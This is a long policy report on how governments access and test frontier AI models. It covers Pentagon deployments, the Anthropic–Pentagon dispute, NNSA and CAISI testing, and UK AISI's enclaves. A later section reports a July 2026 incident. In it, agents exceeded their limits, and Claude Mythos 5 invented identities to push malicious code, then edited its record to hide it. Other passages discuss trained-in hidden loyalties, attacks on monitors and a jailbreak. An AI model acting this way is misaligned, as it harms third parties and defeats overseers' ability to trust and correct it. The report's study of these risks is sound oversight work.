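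Microsoft already hosted OpenAI's models for commercial customers, so the classified copy put the weights at another site without requiring OpenAI to trust another company. Anthropic has similar ties to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts Claude for the government and, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), owns at least 10 per cent of Anthropic's stock. A government laboratory would have to earn developers' trust from the start.

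### How a model gets in, and who can change it

Claude became available on classified networks in November 2024 through Palantir, which sells data software to the military. Palantir offered it on AWS servers accredited at Impact Level 6, which covers information up to Secret. Anthropic later trained versions called Claude Gov, which are less likely to refuse to handle classified material. The Nextgov/FCW article *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the models as saying they could also run in top-secret environments.

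The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happens next and sets out undisputed facts. Anthropic hands the finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The companies do not appear to have said whether someone carries the file in by hand or passes it through a guarded transfer point.

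The cloud company and the Pentagon then test the model's security and behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with people's and with a baseline. Anthropic responds to questions but does not run or supervise the tests. Once the Pentagon approves the model, staff use it through an application such as Palantir's.

Once the model is deployed, Anthropic cannot log in, read prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It cannot patch a fault either, because correcting a model means training a replacement, which then has to go through the same tests. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company's cleared engineers can work on a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision.

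Neither side appears to have said publicly who holds the encryption keys. A server needs the key to load encrypted weights, so whoever controls the key can stop the model from starting again after a restart. If the servers had to request the key from Anthropic, Anthropic would have a kill switch. Its evidence that it has no kill switch implies that the cloud company, the contractor or the Pentagon holds the key.

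The agency also has a limited view, since it can see what its staff ask and how the model answers but cannot tell from those exchanges how Anthropic trained the model.

### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban.

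The Pentagon accepted these terms until autumn 2025, when the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a platform for staff across the department. The Pentagon then asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for decisions to kill, since a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. It also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

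For the Pentagon, the issue was who makes the rules. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its negotiations, told reporters, including Breaking Defense (2026), that Congress and the agencies do and that no company should add its own. He told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon wanted guardrails, but ones tuned for military work. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, he said that the department had offered compromises.

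Michael recalled a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Anthropic denies ever seeking a role in operational decisions, and it proposed contract language to rule one out. The two accounts are not far apart, because a company may see its offer to consider exceptions as flexible even though a commander in the middle of an operation would see it as a veto.

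On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The Pentagon formally applied the label in early March under two laws, and cancelled an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost until the military had replaced them.

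### Two laws and two rulings

Challenges under the two laws went to different courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It also ruled that the government had not shown that Anthropic was a supply chain risk as the first law defines one. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a saboteur. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The court accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

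On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on the second law, by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

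The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant a rehearing. Anthropic and the Pentagon do not appear to have settled.

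The majority's fear is harder to answer than the claim about a kill switch, because a developer can train a behaviour into a model before delivery, and that behaviour stays in the weights wherever they are moved. The Pentagon tests models by prompting them, and prompting did not reveal the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into Qwen. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic trained a hidden behaviour into its models. As Anthropic notes in its brief, a saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms quietly. The same risk exists with every other supplier, including those that agreed to the terms.

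### The safeguards OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, says the company shares both of Anthropic's red lines and has a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also says OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

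The contract allows "all lawful purposes", much the same wording Anthropic had refused, but adds limits. The Pentagon may not use the model to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or its own policy requires human control. A clause added on 2 March bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. Defence intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

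OpenAI argues that these limits would survive a change in the law because the contract refers to the laws as they stand today. The clauses it has published cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date but do not exclude later amendments to the surveillance laws, so the Pentagon's lawyers could interpret the clauses differently.

OpenAI relies more on technical control. It supplies the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and can update them. It also promises not to provide versions without safety training, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers work with the government. The table compares these arrangements with what the California court found about Claude Gov.

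| Question | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the safety filters? | No filter can block a prompt | OpenAI |
| Can the developer see how the military uses the model? | Not directly | It can verify that its red lines hold, but it has not explained what its staff see |
| Can the developer change anything after delivery? | No, it has to supply a new model | It can update the filters |
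| Can the developer stop the model? | It has no technical means | It can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, but has not described a technical means |

OpenAI's approach gives the developer more control, if it works as described. The company also claims that supplying the model only through the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, since these would need a copy of the model on the device. The argument is fair for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon that stays connected could take instructions from a model in a data centre. In a memo to staff, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal.

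### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). An agreement with the Pentagon did not always make a company's models available immediately. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses.

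Michael told reporters that by 10 September, about a week after the deadline, the military had moved roughly 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude. He expected the move to be finished by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, a military data system that Palantir runs, had switched to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok months earlier. Much less is public about the terms for Google's and xAI's models than about OpenAI's.

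Michael considered it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever company made it. Because a deployed model never improves, a supplier can pressure an agency by withholding the next version, even if the supplier has no back door. Having several suppliers reduces that pressure but puts more developers' weights in classified data centres.

### Control over use in a research facility

A developer that shares weights may therefore worry that they will be stolen, or that the government will keep them secure but train out the model's refusals or use the model for something the contract forbids. The California court's account contains no finding that the Pentagon broke Anthropic's terms, but the threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that a contract is weaker protection when the customer can also invoke emergency powers. A government worries instead that a developer with technical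 control could switch the model off or change how it behaves.

The parties can shift that control by deciding who holds the keys. If the agency holds them, the developer cannot interrupt its work. If the developer issues keys that expire, it can end the arrangement by not renewing them. An army could not accept this for a system it uses in combat, but a research laboratory could, because an interruption would only delay a study. The laboratory would still need a guaranteed minimum period so that the developer could not cut off an embarrassing investigation.

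Another option is to require both the agency and the developer to sign any software that runs beside the weights. With confidential computing, the chip could prove to the developer that only the agreed software was running, without revealing secret prompts. The developer would then know that nobody had removed a filter, and the agency would know that nobody had changed one remotely. The agency could also hold the key, so the approved version would keep running during a dispute. This depends on chips that can resist tampering by the people who own the building, and the SL5 draft found no commercial chip with all the desired protections.

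The SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data could also help here, because it would slow the government down if it tried to send an altered model to another agency. But the government could still remove the hardware from its own building or carry out a drive, so the developer would want one of its staff among the custodians who must approve such operations.

Safety research makes the terms harder to write, because researchers often need to remove the safeguards that a developer wants to protect. If OpenAI applied its promise not to supply models without safety training to a laboratory, evaluators there could not get the helpful-only versions they ask for. A workable contract would have to let researchers alter the model inside the site and forbid anyone from using the altered version elsewhere.

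### No known white-box research

None of these deployments is known to allow white-box research. The Pentagon's evaluations of Claude test its behaviour, and OpenAI mentions safety researchers but does not mention giving anyone outside the company access to the model's internals. Even ordinary software access can be missing. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, had no programming interface, so staff could not build agents on it.

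The weights are already on the cloud company's servers, so the company could in principle install tools that record activations or fine-tune a copy. The developer would have to agree, the government would have to approve the new software, and the researchers would need clearances. If the Pentagon fears that a supplier might build hidden behaviour into a model, it should want to examine the activations and training data of every model it buys.

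## US government testing in classified settings

The Pentagon tests models because it wants to use them, while other US agencies test them to find out what harm they could do. Some of the testing for harm depends on classified information that no developer has.

### Nuclear tests of Claude

In April 2024 the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the programme public that November. NNSA staff red-teamed the model, posing as malicious users to try to get dangerous answers, and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had run in a top-secret environment, although Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 went into service at about the same time.

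Anthropic could not have done this work alone, because judging the answers requires classified knowledge of how the weapons work. The company withheld the findings because they were sensitive, so outsiders don't know whether Claude's answers contained dangerous information.

The programme did lead to a safeguard on the public version of Claude. After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation is about building weapons rather than reactors, medicine or policy. The list was written at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and the company used it to build a classifier. To test the classifier without showing the NNSA real users' conversations, Anthropic generated test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had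 labelled them correctly.

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. Since every error was a missed weapons prompt, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were about weapons. If there were 300 prompts in all, only about 80 were harmless, and the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4 per cent even though none of those 80 raised a false alarm.

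That uncertainty matters because almost every real conversation is harmless. If one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, the classifier would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each real attempt it caught. Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on some real traffic, for example on conversations about Middle East news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

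For this to work, only a list of warning signs, some example prompts and the NNSA's judgments on the labels had to leave the classified side. No public information suggests that the testers examined the model's internals.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, covers more companies and more kinds of risk. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements promised access to each company's major new models before and after release, but did not require anyone to publish the results.

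The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, described them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

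The new agreements also "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the models will undergo classified testing, but NIST's wording only allows for it. NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations, if any, were classified.

A tester's login is more valuable to a thief if it gives access to a model version without safeguards, because the thief could get dangerous help without bypassing refusals.

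### Whether any weights changed hands

Neither CAISI nor the developers appear to have said whether CAISI has ever received a model's weights. NIST's statement that developers "provide CAISI with models" could mean that they send CAISI the weights or that they give it an account on their own servers.

| Testing | What the testers are known to have had | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA's tests of Claude | Prompts and answers | A top-secret environment, which Anthropic has not identified |
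| CAISI's evaluations | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | Not public |
| Previews under the June 2026 executive order | "Access" for up to 30 days | Not public |

Most of CAISI's tests probably ran on the developers' servers. A developer can offer a version of its model without safeguards over a private connection, which is quicker than delivering the weights and avoids creating another copy of them. CAISI also has little money for the hardware that several companies' largest models would need. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

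Unlike unclassified tests, classified tests require the model to run where the classified information is kept, as at Los Alamos. The NNSA's tests therefore almost certainly involved a copy of Claude's weights on a classified system. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, so the copy was probably in Amazon's cloud and not on the NNSA's own computers. The testers could have used the model without being able to open the file containing its weights.

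CAISI could do something similar with the models that cloud companies already host on classified networks. For an unreleased model, the developer would have to deliver a new copy.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that gave the government's previews a more formal basis. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers testing in section 3. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things.

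The agencies had to create a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations, with a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government together choose these partners, which are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model early so that they can fix their own systems.

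The order makes the government's access subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" terms and to limits on use and disclosure. The inclusion of insider risk is significant because it treats the government's own staff as a possible threat. But the order sets no standard for any of these protections and never mentions weights. If "access" means a login, the government mainly has to guard accounts and test results, but if it means a copy of the weights, the government needs the much stronger protections in RAND's upper security levels.

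Section 3 is also narrow. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model could complete the process without anyone checking whether it deceives its overseers. Because the 30-day preview comes before a planned release, it leaves out the internal models that worried Mills's sources at Anthropic and OpenAI.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The longest preview under the US order is 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, which is about the minimum that the EU's code sets for most evaluations.

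### Temporary access and a copy

When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can end a preview by closing the testers' accounts, and the government keeps only its prompts, the model's answers and the testers' notes. If the government has the weights, the preview ends only when government staff delete every copy, including backups, and the developer has no reliable way to check that they have. Encryption keys that expire would help if nobody had already copied the decrypted weights.

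A shorter stay reduces the risk to each model. At a site with a 1 per cent chance of losing a given model in a year, a model that stays for 30 days faces a risk of about 0.08 per cent. But if the site receives a new model every month, an intruder always has something to steal. The Congressional Research Service warns more generally that attackers may target federal systems because the order could concentrate sensitive details about models there.

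Time limits hinder researchers more than ordinary testers. A month is enough to run a prepared set of hacking tests, but may not be enough to build tools for reading a new model's activations, find something odd and work out what it means. The researchers also cannot return to the model afterwards, as they could if they had their own copy.

The 30-day limit is also poorly suited to classified testing. Judging by the slow start at Los Alamos, installation and approval could take up most of that time unless the agency had prepared its system in advance.

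Trump issued a second document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on 5 June. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which points towards securing the developers' own sites. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include technical support and joint testing.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

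Section 3 disclaims any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

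The government has not published the order. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the order's most likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends these letters about chip sales to China, but it had never sent one this broad.

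The government was worried about a jailbreak, reported by Amazon, that got past the models' safeguards on finding software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It then trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but made false alarms more likely during ordinary coding. CMOtech US reports that Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

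The Commerce Department withdrew its controls at the end of June, and Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of releasing it publicly as it had planned, and said the government had asked it to do so. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

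Critics with very different politics concluded that the arrangement was not really voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it a system of involuntary preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI must have had the treatment of Anthropic in mind when it agreed to the government's request, but concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

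The withdrawal was consistent with the wording of the order, because the disclaimer applies only to section 3 and the Commerce Department appears to have used a separate law. The government also did not punish Anthropic for refusing a preview, since the framework did not yet exist. OpenAI's case is better evidence about the preview. The company could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market with a single letter.

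The government stopped people from using Anthropic's models without holding the weights itself, so it doesn't need a copy to control a release. After this episode, a developer may be less willing to let scientists at a government research facility study a model closely if a bad finding could lead to a similar order. A research agreement could reduce that worry by giving the developer a fixed period to correct a fault before other agencies act on it, except in emergencies.

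### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what it contained. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

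Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The first release consisted of 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, showed. On 30 October the government sent Protect Democracy a letter and an index of 30 further records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the index:

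| Record | Length | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July |
| Draft executive order, which the government cites on the legal authority for the framework | 7 pages | 24 May |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying approved trusted partners | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September |

The messages' titles and dates show that officials were clearing organisations for early access to models. The first message is dated the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and about five weeks before the framework was complete. The framework is seven pages long, so it could state general terms for protecting a model, but it could hardly contain security requirements as detailed as RAND's or the SL5 draft's unless it refers to other documents.

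To justify withholding the records, the government argued that disclosure could do grave damage to national security, that the lists of partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, and that some of the material was legally privileged. The national security exemption protects only information that officials have properly classified. If the framework was unclassified in early August, as Constantin reported, then either officials classified at least part of it later or the government's national security claim is weak.

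Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmarks than for the framework. Publishing the tests could show foreign hackers which abilities worry the NSA most and let a developer train a model to score just below a threshold. Those reasons don't apply to rules about who may use a model, how the government must protect it and when it must delete any copy. The United States publishes its construction standards for SCIFs, which guard far more sensitive material.

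Objections from outside government are partly about power. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that secrecy favours the large companies that saw the rules over open-source developers, who were largely left out. A developer negotiating with a government laboratory also can't use the framework's terms as a precedent unless it has seen them.

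The framework was still unpublished in early December, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the government may withhold it.

### The NSA and CAISI

The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process could notice. The federation also notes that the order has no criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that NIST publish some and that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

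The NSA is well qualified for the job, with expertise in finding software flaws and long experience of protecting secrets. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so a model that is unusually good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during a preview. It is not publicly known whether the framework stops the NSA from using one in its own operations. A developer could reasonably want a written ban on such use before handing over a model without safeguards, and even more so before handing over the weights.

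CAISI would be better suited to open research, but it has lost much of its public role. In June, White House officials told it to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies implement the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, links the instruction to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokesperson replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

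Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, also criticized the restrictions. In a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside it and publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned the public about security flaws in Chinese models.

By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent director. According to ABC News, officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

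CAISI would need more money to do research on model weights. Its budget is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, UK AISI, and has to cover tests of models from at least five developers. A secure site with its own chips, guards and interpretability researchers would cost far more, so CAISI would probably have to work in another agency's building or on the developers' premises.

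## The UK AI Security Institute and enclaves run by developers

CAISI's British counterpart, UK AISI, publishes far more research but does not appear to hold the weights of any closed frontier model. Its record is the best public guide to how much a government body can learn while the developer keeps the weights.

### What UK AISI can see

Developers work with UK AISI voluntarily. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. It has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, in addition to its work with Anthropic and OpenAI. In October it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to set mandatory requirements for developers.

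Several of UK AISI's published studies of closed models went beyond what a customer could do. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI's researchers non-public tools and details of their safeguards to help them look for weaknesses. Two months later, UK AISI published alignment tests that included an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026, it described attacks on the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their models. It has also run hacking tests with the developers' classifiers switched off.

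All of this is possible without the weights. UK AISI does not appear to have published a study of a closed frontier model's activations, though it may have done such work privately. Its auditing game for sandbagging used open-weight models.

Developers can also withhold access. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such testing. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the British government.

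Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The British and American institutes had agreed in April 2024 to share access to models.

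### How UK AISI protects its tests

The security measures that UK AISI has published are mostly meant to contain the models it tests. It runs AI agents in virtual machines isolated from its other systems. In July 2026, it described using frontier models to search its research platform for configuration errors.

The institute has also found weaknesses. In an experiment published in April 2026, its engineers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its own operator was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

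These measures would help a site that held weights, but they are weak evidence of how well UK AISI could stop a spy from copying a file. The institute does not appear to have published a RAND security level or a standard for storing weights.

### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what the team then found. Researchers had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. They had given the models open internet access, partly to let them download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

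In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used the accounts.

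A badly written prompt partly caused the misbehaviour. In some runs, it led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without exceeding the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. UK AISI found no resulting harm, and is unsure when, or to what extent, the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, and UK AISI did not report any theft of weights. It has not said where the models ran, but they were probably on the developers' servers, since developers' classifiers normally operate there. If so, keeping the weights with the developer did nothing to contain the model, because the danger came from the tester's internet connection. A developer-hosted enclave therefore has to limit which outside systems the model can reach, in addition to controlling access to the model.

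The misbehaviour began on 25 July, three days before the alert, and that delay is also relevant to theft. A terabyte of weights could be sent in three days at about 31 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. A transfer that large might have set off an alarm sooner, but UK AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

Within an hour of the alert, the institute stopped every run and isolated the machines. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. The institute now limits internet access more tightly, monitors tests as they run and has reassessed how it designs them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) credits the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, with helping to make the changes.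 According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review its rules for outside testers, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

In the investigation, Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or had realised they were being tested. Transcripts cannot easily settle this, because a model that suspects a test may not write that down. Deeper access might help, because researchers could look for the suspicion in the model's activations if they could train a probe to recognise it reliably.

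### A room at the developer's site

The simplest developer-hosted enclave is a locked room with computers that can run the model and have no outside connection. Researchers hand over their code and data for scanning, work under supervision, and take nothing away until someone has checked their results.

A room suits exploratory work better than the other arrangements if the developer lets researchers write and run code freely. They can notice something odd in one layer and look at the next a minute later. The SL5 draft would ban such interactive work inside a Weight Enclave, so a developer that followed it would lose much of this benefit. A less strict developer could allow the work and rely on the supervisor and the lack of an outside connection, because a visitor might remember how many layers the model has but could not memorise the weights.

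Visits burden both sides, because researchers have to travel and the developer has to provide staff who understand the researchers' work. UK AISI announced an office in San Francisco in 2024, which makes it easier to send staff to American developers. But another export-control order like the one in June 2026 would bar most British researchers from the enclave.

The terms of a visit can limit research more than the facility does. The outside investigators who worked on OpenAI's premises after the Hugging Face breach could not query the main model involved.

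### A remote interface

Researchers can avoid the journey if the developer runs their code. They write a program, test it on an open-weight model and send it to the developer. The developer checks the program, runs it on the servers that hold the weights and returns only the results it approves. To test whether a probe detects lies, for example, a researcher could submit the probe and 10,000 labelled replies and get back a single score, while the activations stay on the developer's servers.

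Limits on the size of the results make it very hard to steal the whole model this way. If a developer released one megabyte of results a day, a researcher would need a million days, or about 2,700 years, to extract a terabyte. Small secrets, such as the number of layers in the model, could still get out, as they could under the SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data.

A researcher using an enclave run by the developer has to trust the developer much more than one working in a secure room. The developer sees the program, the test data and the results, and could run the program on a different model without the researcher knowing. It could also train its next model on the test data, and that model would then score well on the test whether or not it had improved.

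### One job in a protected chip

Confidential computing is meant to reduce that need for trust. The developer's weights and the researcher's test data are loaded into protected hardware, and neither side can read the other's files. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the process in enough detail to follow one job from start to finish.

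Each organisation first set up a server for its own files. It paired each secret file with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents. A third machine, in Microsoft's cloud, contained the enclave, which consisted of an Nvidia H100 chip and an AMD processor, both with confidential computing features.

A researcher then wrote the test program using only the mock files and submitted it with rules on which files the program could use, how it could run and who could receive the output. Staff at both organisations read the program and the rules. They could also check the enclave through attestation, in which the hardware uses a built-in key to sign a record of all the software loaded on the machine, from the start-up code to the application. Services run by Nvidia and Microsoft verified the signatures.

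Once both sides had signed their approval, their servers sent the real model and the real test data to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the program and sent the output to the researcher, the only person the rules allowed to receive it. The enclave then erased what was left and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The file transfers and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the remaining time, nearly 27 minutes, writing, reading and approving. At that rate, a researcher who wanted to try 20 small changes in a day would need more than nine hours, even if the developer's staff stayed on the call. Each change would still take much less time than the two hours in the earlier illustration of the SL5 draft's rules.

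### What the trials proved

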